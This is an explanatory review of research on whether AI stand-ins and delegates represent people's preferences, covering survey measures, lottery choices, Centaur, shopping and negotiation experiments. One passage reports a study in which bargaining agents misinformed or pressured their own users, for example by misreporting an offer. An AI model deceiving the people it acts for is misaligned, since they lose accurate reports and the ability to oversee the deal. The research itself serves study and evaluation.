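# Can AI represent what people want? The evidence on individual preferences and on group decisions

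## What it means to represent a person's preferences, and how it is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Researchers and companies now use them as stand-ins for particular people. An LLM might fill in a survey as someone else would, or bargain, vote or argue for that person. One question is whether the stand-in chooses as the person would. Another is whether the combined answers of many stand-ins, such as a poll result or a vote count, match what the group wants. These questions can have different answers. The average can be right even when many stand-ins are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If each stand-in is slightly wrong in the same direction, the errors don't cancel and can change the result of a close vote.

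Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, have met both questions in their own proposals. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated them in March 2023 in *A proposal for importing society's values*, a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Everyone wants an AI aligned with their own preferences, but somebody also has to decide what anyone may use AI for and how it behaves by default, and those decisions concern a group. For the second problem Leike proposed simulating public deliberation:

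1. Collect questions of value that AI systems face, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to study and debate these questions, with AI help on the facts, and record what they do. Each also writes a page or two on the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that background text.
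4. On a new question, let copies of the model with different backgrounds debate, then combine their conclusions into an answer.

Simulating an assembly saves money and time. A reasonably representative assembly of real people costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. Training an AI system can require millions of such judgments, and the blog essay *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* notes that a deployed model might need several in a single chat. Leike meant the simulation as a cheap approximation, with people still taking part in the important decisions. Its quality still depends on how accurately it imitates the people in the assembly.

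A second idea is to give each person (the principal) an AI delegate that acts, votes or argues on their behalf. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses "augmented democracy", in which every citizen controls an agent that could vote for them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a person's views and keeps taking part in discussions when the person cannot. Delegates are appealing because human attention no longer limits how many people can take part. It is less clear how closely a delegate should copy its principal. *One Person, One Bot* compares a delegate to a hired lawyer, who serves the client's interests with expertise the client lacks, and a good lawyer sometimes does things the client would not have thought of.

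### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, an interview or an instruction. A revealed preference is what the person's actual choices imply they want.

In shareholder voting, what investors ask for can differ from what they do. People who own shares through a mutual fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. Investors increasingly demand a stronger say, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025). Yet when the asset manager Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose how the fund would vote for them, 2% of those eligible opted in. This suggests that nearly all of them can do without a say, even though the demand suggests that investors want one.

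The evidence doesn't establish either reading. The investors who made the demands may not be the ones who received the offer. One small investor's vote rarely changes anything, so hours of reading may not be worth it even to someone who cares about the result. The pilot also offered ready-made bundles of policies, and an investor might have liked none of them. At most, the 98% showed that this offer was not worth their effort, and they may still be unhappy with how the manager votes. People also make mistakes when they choose, and a purchase record doesn't distinguish a shopper who misread the price from one who was happy to pay it.

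What people say has a different weakness, which is that their answers often change. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that, for at least 75 years, survey researchers have found that about a quarter of respondents answer differently when asked the same question again, even if nothing material has changed in between. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) points out that seemingly trivial changes to a questionnaire's form also change the answers. Researchers disagree about why. Many respondents may have no settled preference to report, or the questions may measure preferences badly, but Jenke and King reject both explanations. The cause matters for stand-ins because, if people hold stable preferences but report them with error, a stand-in that reproduced every answer would reproduce the errors too.

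An AI could also try to represent the views a person would reach on reflection. Fulay and colleagues suggest that an AI representative could eventually predict how an investor would vote with far more time and knowledge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the most ambitious version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", as roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it does, and understood themselves perfectly. Leike cautioned that people's values tend to change as they learn and think more critically, so a simulated citizen who is cleverer than the original may no longer hold the original's values. He proposed representing people's present values, waiting for real people to change their minds, and then recording new debates.

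A study can give people a few days to learn and argue before asking them again, but it cannot observe what they would want if they knew everything. So in practice, researchers compare a stand-in with something the person it represents said or did. A high score means the stand-in agrees with that record, including any mistakes the person made.

### What has to match

An obvious standard is a perfect copy: in every situation, the stand-in is as likely as the person to say any given thing. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, consider this standard both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because much of what people say, such as how they phrase an objection, makes no difference to the decision. It is too loose because any real copy will be imperfect, and in a discussion of several rounds, a small difference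 early on changes what everyone responds to later. Comparing single replies misses how these differences build up.

Their alternative looks at outcomes. Take a set of decision procedures, and let Q measure how good an outcome is for each participant. Run each procedure once with the real people and once with some or all of them replaced by stand-ins. The gap in representation is then

gap = the largest difference, over all the procedures and all the measures Q, between expected Q with the people and expected Q with the stand-ins.

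A gap of zero means perfect representation. An exact copy of a person always achieves it, and a stand-in that differs only in features the procedures ignore can achieve it too. How well an agent represents someone therefore depends on the procedure. An agent that gets its principal's yes or no right but garbles the reasons would be adequate for a ballot, but could do real damage in a negotiation.

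Leike faced the same choice when considering how to test his simulated citizens. The standard training measure, how well the model predicts the recorded words, mostly reflects whether it gets the phrasing right. Participants could instead rate how well the model expresses their values. The test closest to what matters would compare the simulated assembly's decisions with those of a real one, but it is also the most expensive. Most researchers use a cheaper test and compare the model's answers to questions with people's own answers.

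### Measures for one person at a time

For questions with separate options, such as a choice among parties, the usual measure is the match rate:

match rate = answers on which stand-in and person agree ÷ all answers compared.

A near miss counts the same as a wild one, which is wasteful on a scale from 1 to 7. For scales, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance between the person's answer and the stand-in's:

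accuracy = 1 − MAD ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer).

If the person answers 5 and the stand-in answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

Since people do not always agree with themselves, perfect agreement is an odd thing to demand of a stand-in. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, therefore had every participant answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The share of answers that a person repeats is their test-retest consistency, and

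normalised accuracy = the stand-in's accuracy ÷ the person's test-retest consistency.

If a person repeats 80% of their answers when asked the same questions again, a stand-in that matches 60% of their original answers scores 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). A score of 1 means the stand-in matches the person's original answers as often as the person does when asked again.

A stand-in can have a normalised accuracy of 0.9 while being right only 45% of the time, if the person repeats only half their answers. The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose someone would say yes to a question on 80% of occasions and no on the rest, independently each time. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A stand-in that always answers yes agrees with them 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is about 1.18. It predicts the person's answers better than their own earlier answers do because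 it leaves out the random variation.

### Measures of who differs from whom

Correlation across people takes one question and tests whether the stand-ins give higher answers for the people who answered higher. Write h for each person's answer, t for the answer of that person's stand-in, and h̄ and t̄ for the two averages:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) ÷ √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that, across people, the stand-ins' answers have no linear relationship to the people's own answers. To average r over many questions, Peng and colleagues convert each value with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], then average the z values and convert the result back to r.

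Correlation across questions uses the same formula as correlation across people, but compares one person's answers to many questions with their stand-in's answers to those questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls correlation across people "item-level" and correlation across questions "participant-profile", and computes both on ranks. The two are easy to confuse, but a high correlation across questions is much easier to achieve. Suppose one person rates their agreement with three statements as 6, 4 and 2, and another rates theirs as 7, 5 and 3. A stand-in that answers 6, 4 and 2 for both has a correlation across questions of exactly 1 with each person. It has captured only that the first statement is popular and the third is not. Because it gives both people the same rating for each statement, it cannot show who agrees more. The correlation across people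 is needed to test whether stand-ins can predict which people will buy a product or back a candidate.

Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Stand-ins built from demographics alone might answer 3 for both, while stand-ins built from much fuller data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

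Coarser measures compare the stand-ins and the people as groups, without matching each stand-in to a person. One is the gap between the stand-ins' average answer and the people's, divided by the standard deviation of the people's answers (the signed form is called Glass's Δ). Another is the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations, which shows whether the stand-ins' answers vary as much as the people's.

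### Baselines

These numbers mean little without a baseline, because a stand-in can score well without any information about the person. The stand-in being tested is usually a digital twin, an LLM that receives data about one real person, often hundreds of their earlier answers, and answers as that person would. Peng and colleagues compare their scores with three baselines. The first is random answers, with every point on the scale equally likely. The second is an "empty persona", an LLM that gets the same prompt for everyone, with no personal information. The third is a demographics-only persona, an LLM that receives only facts such as age, sex and party, 14 of them in this study.

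A simple model from Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, shows why the empty persona matters. Let θ be the person's true preference, and μ the LLM's prior, meaning its picture of people in general. On average, the stand-in expresses

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Their example has Alice and Bob planning a weekend. Alice's taste is 80% for introverted activities, and Bob's is 30%. If the prior is 50% and λ is one half, Alice's stand-in expresses 65% and Bob's 40%, so both drift toward the middle. Now add a third friend whose taste happens to be 50%. That friend gets perfect representation without revealing anything, and a perfect score there is no evidence that the system learned anything about them. An empty persona shows roughly what μ alone can achieve, and the twin's lead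 over it is what the personal data bought. The demographics-only persona sets a harder test, since a twin that cannot beat it may be using hundreds of answers to arrive at a stereotype.

### Ten people and a stand-in that always answers 5

Ten people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. Their answers are 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, with an average of 5. A stand-in that answers 5 for everybody is exactly right for six people and one point off for four. Its MAD is 4/10 = 0.4, and its accuracy is 1 − 0.4/6, or 93%, even though it does not distinguish between the people at all. Its correlation across people is undefined, because the formula divides by zero when all the stand-in's answers are the same. Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.

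Two other stand-ins provide a comparison for that 93%. One answers a point too high for every person. The other picks whole numbers at random, and the table gives its expected values.

| Stand-in | Match rate | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | 60% | 93% | counted as 0 | 5 |
| One point too high for everyone | 0% | 83% | 1 | 6 |
| Random whole number, 1 to 7 | 14% | 68% | 0 | 4 |

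Random answers score 68% because the scale limits how far off an answer can be. The stand-in that puts all ten people in the right order has the worst match rate, and its accuracy is ten points lower than that of the stand-in that cannot order them at all.

The constant stand-in, which always answers 5, gets the group's average exactly right, but both stand-ins miscount support for a proposal. If an answer of 6 or 7 counts as support, two of the ten people support it. The constant stand-in predicts no supporters, and the one with the perfect correlation incorrectly predicts a large majority of eight.

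## Choices under risk: past choices compared with written instructions

Survey respondents lose no money by answering carelessly, so experimental economists pay people according to what they choose. The choices are often between lotteries, which are gambles with known prizes and known odds. The same method works for AI agents. An agent chooses a lottery for someone, and researchers pay that person whatever it yields and check whether the person would have chosen the same one. Researchers can also use this method to compare two ways of telling an agent what the person wants, written instructions (a stated preference) and a record of past choices (a revealed preference).

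Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, made this comparison with 267 adults in the United States:

1. Each person chose between two lotteries, 13 times.
2. With those choices still on view, they wrote instructions for an agent that would later choose for them in similar pairs.
3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should receive the choices or the instructions.
4. They chose for themselves in 13 new pairs. Nobody told them that these choices would serve as the test, so they had no reason to stick to what they had written.

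Two agents, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then chose an option from each new pair. The "choice agent" received the person's 13 earlier choices, and the "instruction agent" received only the written instructions.

Everyone received $5 plus the outcome of one lottery, drawn at random from one of four sets of picks: the choice agent's, the instruction agent's, their preferred agent's, or their own. So vague instructions could cost them money. Ellis and Huang dropped 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions, to keep only human writing, and six whose instructions were useless (one wrote "select A"). Dropping those six makes the instruction agent look slightly better than it should, because real users will also write useless instructions.

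### What each kind of information adds

Ellis and Huang report that the choice agent matched 74% of the new choices and the instruction agent 71%. The gap is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13.

| What the prediction uses | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
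| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Most of the score comes from knowing what people in general choose. Past choices add nine points and written instructions add six. The easy questions raise every score because one lottery is plainly better or pays much more on average. The choice agent was right on 99% of the easy questions and 69% of the hard ones, where the two lotteries were closer in value or harder to compare.

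Two past choices can work as well as the written instructions if they come from the harder questions. An easy question reveals little about a person because nearly everyone answers it the same way.

The economic model in the last row, expected utility, assumes that a person puts a value on each prize, multiplies it by the chance of winning, and picks the lottery with the higher total. Ellis and Huang estimated how much each person dislikes risk and allowed for some random error. An LLM that only matches this model has probably extracted most of the information in 13 choices, so a more capable LLM may not do much better. Repeating the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

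The 65% baseline probably makes the personal information look more useful than it is. A rule that gives everyone the most popular answer to each question would score at least about 65%, and possibly more, because no other method that ignores individual differences can beat it on average. If it scored 70%, the instructions would add one point and the choices four. Ellis and Huang did not ask people the same questions twice, so nobody can convert the 74% into a normalised accuracy.

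### Is the writing at fault?

Ellis and Huang argue that people's written instructions do worse than their past choices because people have trouble putting their preferences into words. To test this, they gave Claude each person's 13 choices, along with the information and directions that person had received, and asked it to write the instructions. An agent using Claude's instructions matched 73% of the new choices, which was significantly better than with the person's own instructions and statistically indistinguishable from the agent that used the past choices. Written instructions can therefore convey nearly all the information in the choices.

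Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. People used words like "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. Instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote scored 71%, no better than people's own, but the same model reached 74% when given Claude's instructions. This fits the idea that the quality of the text matters.

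The two agents' scores were also closer together when a person's instructions resembled Claude's. I would put less weight on this second piece of evidence because the relationship is weak, with similarity accounting for about 1% of the variation in the gap between the scores.

None of this explains what goes wrong when people write instructions. They may know what they want but describe it badly, or they may not have noticed the pattern in their own choices. They may also have decided a longer text was not worth the effort, since the experiment required them to spend only 60 seconds on the writing page.

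The test also favours the choice agent, because it treats people's later choices as the correct answers. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payout" and means it, but then misjudges which of two complicated options has the higher average. An agent that follows the instruction is marked wrong for doing what the person asked, while an agent that has learned the person's habit of misjudging such pairs is marked right.

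### Allais-type choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that expected utility rules out. Six of the 13 questions in each round test for patterns of this kind. One of them, the common ratio effect, works as follows, with prizes of $30 and $40 for illustration:

- Question 1: A is $30 for certain, and B is an 80% chance of $40.
- Question 2: C is a 25% chance of $30, and D is a 20% chance of $40.

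Question 2 is question 1 with both chances of winning cut to a quarter. Write u(30) and u(40) for the value that a person puts on each prize, and let winning nothing be worth 0. Under expected utility, they prefer A to B if

u(30) > 0.8 × u(40),

and they prefer C to D if

0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40).

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives the first line, so anyone who takes A should also take C. But many people take A and D. They prefer a certain prize when there is one, but when both options are unlikely to win, they choose the larger prize.

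If this person told the agent to "avoid risk", it would correctly choose A but wrongly choose C. If they told it to "take the higher average payout", it would wrongly choose B ($32 against $30) but correctly choose D ($8 against $7.50). To get both choices right, they would need an instruction like "take a sure thing if there is one, otherwise go for the bigger prize". Even that would not have been enough in this experiment, because in the new pairs Ellis and Huang replaced the certain prize with a 95% chance of winning it, so the agent would have to guess whether 95% counts as sure.

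Each person could show up to four reversals of this kind, in either direction. A quarter showed none, and for them the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the instruction agent's match rate and 2.6 in the choice agent's. By these estimates, the match rate for someone with all four reversals would be about 61% with the instruction agent and 68% with the choice agent. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complex preferences, which are harder to describe than to act on.

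These people may have been choosing carelessly, since someone who picked at random would show two of the four reversals on average. That may explain part of why both agents do worse. But no information helps predict random choices, so carelessness alone should shrink the gap between the agents, and the gap grows.

### Choosing the right agent

The averages hide large differences between people. The choice agent did better for 46% of them, the instruction agent for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were poor at telling which agent was better for them. Excluding ties, 56% had picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. On average, those who chose the instruction agent believed it did better than the choice agent, when it actually did worse.

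With only 13 test questions, though, a single question changes a match rate by almost eight percentage points. Some people's "better" agent was better by luck, which nobody could have predicted. The result shows that people cannot reliably pick the better agent over 13 questions, but their judgement might look somewhat better on a longer test.

If an agent is given both the past choices and the written instructions, its decision depends on which one the underlying model follows when they conflict. In the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Two people with identical records could therefore get different decisions because their agents run on different companies' models.

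It is also unclear how far the advantage of past choices extends beyond lotteries. All the relevant information about a lottery is shown on the screen in numbers, and Ellis and Huang designed the new pairs to resemble the old ones. Their opening example is a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Past bookings might have shown that the traveller hates layovers. But if the traveller now has a baby, an agent relying on those bookings could misjudge what the traveller wants, and one written sentence would correct it.

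### Centaur: training on many people's choices

Researchers can train a model on the choices of many people instead of showing a general-purpose model a few choices by one person. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They wrote the experiments out as text and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on that text to produce a model called Centaur. The experiments include lotteries, slot-machine games, memory tests and choices between money now and more money later.

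Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Their measure rewards a model for having put a high probability on whatever the person actually did:

score = the average of −ln(probability given to the choice the person made).

Centaur scored 0.44 (lower is better), the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialist models from psychology 0.56. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the actual choice, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialist models. It beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

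Even when a person is new to Centaur, the model is given everything they have done so far in the session before each prediction. The specialist models had to use one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this is a disadvantage, since researchers normally fit these models to each individual. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, where the economic model was fitted to each individual, it did as well as the LLM.

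Binz and colleagues' own check supports this. For one set of lottery choices and one experiment on patience, they asked Centaur about each choice separately, without showing it the earlier ones. It then only matched the specialist models, at roughly half the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score given how randomly people behave. With the earlier choices included, it had exceeded that ceiling. In the patience experiment, the earlier choices are especially informative because each offer depends on the person's previous answer, as Oh and Gobet (2026) explain in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. The procedure homes in on the point where the person is indifferent between money now and money later, so the sequence of offers shows how patient they are.

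In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses a task's instructions to predict people's choices. They replaced the instructions for the four tasks it predicts best with an order to always answer J. A model that followed instructions would have answered J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks, although less well than with the real instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

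Oh and Gobet's results suggest that this is only partly right. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance, which agrees with Liu and Ding. When Oh and Gobet also hid what participants saw and what feedback they got, the models fell below chance. The models therefore use the content of the task, and a person's past answers alone are not enough. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants, but small models did clearly worse than large ones on new experiments.

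For an AI delegate, the objection from Namazova and colleagues matters more. Centaur predicts one choice at a time, and after each prediction it is given the person's actual choice. A delegate acting alone gets no such correction. In one of their tests, a player chooses between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on most turns, but it never switches when it plays by itself. Centaur, playing by itself, switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the losing machine to the end. The original Llama predicted people's choices less accurately than Centaur, but it played more like the learning model that Namazova and colleagues used as their standard.

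Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself in a different slot-machine game, where it earned about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur did not show the behaviour the game was designed to detect, which is that people explore more when they have more turns left. Evidently, a model can earn about as much as people while making different choices.

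Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing about the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this case, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection matters less here than a gap in the data, because a stand-in doesn't need to explain its principal. As Oh and Gobet note, nobody in Centaur's data appears in more than one experiment, so the data cannot show whether someone who is cautious with lotteries is also patient with money. A delegate relies on that kind of connection when it uses its principal's choices in one setting to act for them in another.

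### Predicting what someone would buy

Scores are lower for shopping, which is closer to what people might hand over to an agent. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used stated preferences from a survey that asked people whether they would buy various products at a displayed price, such as a 30-pack of juice pouches for $9.43. When respondents answered the same questions again in a later wave, they gave the same answer 85% of the time.

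Digital twins given a person's whole survey history, except the purchase questions, matched 56–57% of their answers to those questions. Deng and colleagues then replaced the history with a short profile based on only seven survey answers, about how much the person restrains their spending and whether they avoid common brands, and added rules for when each trait should matter. The match rate rose to 62–63% on people and products not used to develop the profile, a normalised accuracy of about 0.73. Larger models given the full history did not reliably improve on the small one, so the difficulty seems to be finding the relevant answers among hundreds of others.

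The same researchers, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), examined which answers are relevant in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*. Among 100 respondents, a profile of what a person values, including what they had earlier said they would pay for things, raised accuracy on the purchase questions by about three points. A profile of how the person makes decisions did not measurably improve accuracy. As with the lotteries, a few relevant past answers helped more than a general description.

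All these purchase scores need the same check as the lottery scores. If people turned down two products out of three, a stand-in that always said no would score 67%, higher than the twins with the improved profile.

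## Buying, selling and bargaining through AI agents

The shoppers in those surveys only had to say yes or no to a displayed price. An agent that buys or sells for someone also faces another party who wants the opposite price, and it can fail its principal in two ways: by paying too much for the right thing, or by getting the wrong thing cheaply. For a buyer,

gain from a deal = what the item is worth to the buyer − the price.

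A seller's gain, which economists call surplus, is the price minus what the item is worth to the seller. An agent has to know its principal to judge what an item is worth to them, and it has to bargain well to get a good price. In many experiments, researchers tell participants what everything is worth, so these experiments measure only bargaining.

### Does a stronger model get better deals?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agent and gave each person a $100 budget. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

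Each participant's agent traded in four separate markets at once. In two of them, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people brought in the goods and exchanged them. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants filled in a survey before they learned which market was real.

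Anthropic estimates that, for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. In one case a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer haggling, also found that weaker agents got worse deals. Weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with deals between equally capable agents, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*.

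Bargaining over price is zero-sum. Anthropic estimates that the price would rise by only 23 cents if the buyer and seller both switched from Haiku to Opus.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

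The ranking is weak evidence that people couldn't tell the difference. With 28 people, the result would be statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred Opus. If 61% of people in general preferred it, as in this sample, a study of this size would detect that only about one time in six. People may also have had good reason not to care much about price. The average participant made about five deals in the real market, so an advantage of around $2.50 per deal comes to less than $15. Someone comparing four sets of belongings might care more about getting a particular item, such as a bike.

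The prices measure how well the agents bargained, but only the survey measures whether people got what they wanted. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought the man it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A test of preference prediction would have counted that choice as correct because it matched his taste exactly, but few people want two identical snowboards.

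Anthropic, which makes the model, designed, ran and reported Project Deal. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered and traded with colleagues. Anthropic notes that the market was not especially competitive, whereas companies that sell to strangers have reasons to exploit a buyer's agent.

### Do instructions matter?

Some employees wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not significant.

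Imas, Lee and Misra reached a very different conclusion in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Their participants wrote instructions for agents that would haggle over a used car:

1. Everyone wrote two "playbooks", one for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it.
2. They could try the playbooks out in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them.
3. The agents then bargained over several rounds with other participants' agents. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could otherwise get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. At a price of $19,500, the seller gains $1,500 and the buyer $2,500. Without a deal, both gain nothing.
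4. Each person's bonus was the average of what their two agents gained, divided by 1,000.

For comparison, other people bargained over the same car themselves, in real time. Everyone had the same goal and the same facts, so differences in taste should not have affected the results, and the experiment measures only who got a good price.

The outcomes of deals between agents varied at least as much as those between people, and they depended heavily on who had written the instructions. If only the model's bargaining ability mattered, the deals should have looked much alike. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63%. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that 35% of the deals between people split the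 $4,000 evenly, compared with about 14% of those between agents. It also reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but that their selling agents did better than men's. eLLMo sells simulated customers and uses the results to promote them.

Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency". Participants in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment had trouble describing their own preferences. Imas and colleagues gave participants the goal, and they still differed in how well they could get an agent to pursue it. Delegating can therefore hurt people who haggle well and help people who haggle badly. Two playbooks about one car are too little evidence to tell whether the same people would instruct agents well for other tasks.

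Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with this one, but the two studies tested different things. Anthropic had Claude judge from the interviews whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining, then looked for an effect of that one feature. A playbook can also set an opening offer, the size of each concession, and the point at which to walk away. Aggression can help in one respect and hurt in another. In an MIT competition between agents whose instructions people had written, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warm agents did better overall while dominant ones claimed more of the value. Employees in Project Deal who told their agents to ask for more did tend to sell for more, although sellers with better goods would ask for more anyway.

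The employees also had less opportunity to show skill. They answered an interviewer's questions and Anthropic produced the instructions, whereas participants in the car experiment wrote their own, tested them and earned more if the instructions worked. This might also explain why the two studies disagree about models. Imas reports that better models made little difference, while Anthropic found that the model mattered much more than the instructions. A model given detailed instructions has few decisions to make, while one working from a short interview about someone's belongings has to work out most of the strategy itself.

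Project Deal was also too small to rule out a useful effect of instructions. Anthropic's figures imply a 95% confidence interval in which aggressive buyers paid between about $3 less and $4 more per item. That range includes an effect as large as the advantage of having Opus.

Neither study let people step in while their agents were bargaining. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of letting users do so in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, with LLMs playing the users. In the baseline, the agent had a written description of its user's preferences and limits. Average payouts were 13.7% higher than the baseline when the user stayed involved throughout, and 7.0% higher when the user contributed only at the start. Payouts did not improve when the user just sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you".

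The largest gains came in haggling over a price (36%) and dividing $100 (26%). In two games where the parties divided several goods that they valued differently, an involved user made no significant difference on average. Pan and colleagues point out that success in those games also depends on finding trades that suit both sides, so pushing harder is not enough. In 14.3% of games with a user, however, agents misinformed or pressured their own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Real people might push their agents more or less than these simulated users did.

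### Keeping control or handing over

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three ways of using the same AI in a bargaining game. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips, each of which had a different value to each player. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help available:

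- an adviser, which suggested a move that the player could accept, change or ignore;
- a coach, which commented on the player's own planned move;
- a delegate, which made the move itself, with no veto.

Players could choose on every turn whether to use the help. When asked which kind they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them.

Groups did best with the delegate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues measure a group's result as a share of the largest total gain the chips allowed. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had reached 0.537. Access to the delegate added 0.084, compared with 0.026 for the coach and 0.006 for the adviser. But the evidence for the delegate's advantage is only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.033 that rises to 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help. Groups with the delegate scored about 0.62, even though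 players used it for fewer than half of their proposals and the AI scored only 0.595 in simulations where it played all three seats. Unless people and agents trade better together than agents do alone, some of the gain is probably luck.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", meaning that people ignore good suggestions or make them more cautious. Some players did, and only 31% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But players who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged 71% of the time, and AI-assisted offers led to about as many accepted trades, of about the same value, as in the delegate games. The larger difference was in the offers people made without help, which produced an average joint gain of 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. In the delegate games, good AI proposals may have improved everyone's trading, or the better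 bargainers may have chosen to play by hand because the alternative was to give up control. The adviser also took about ten of a player's 60 seconds to respond, which left less time to consider its suggestion.

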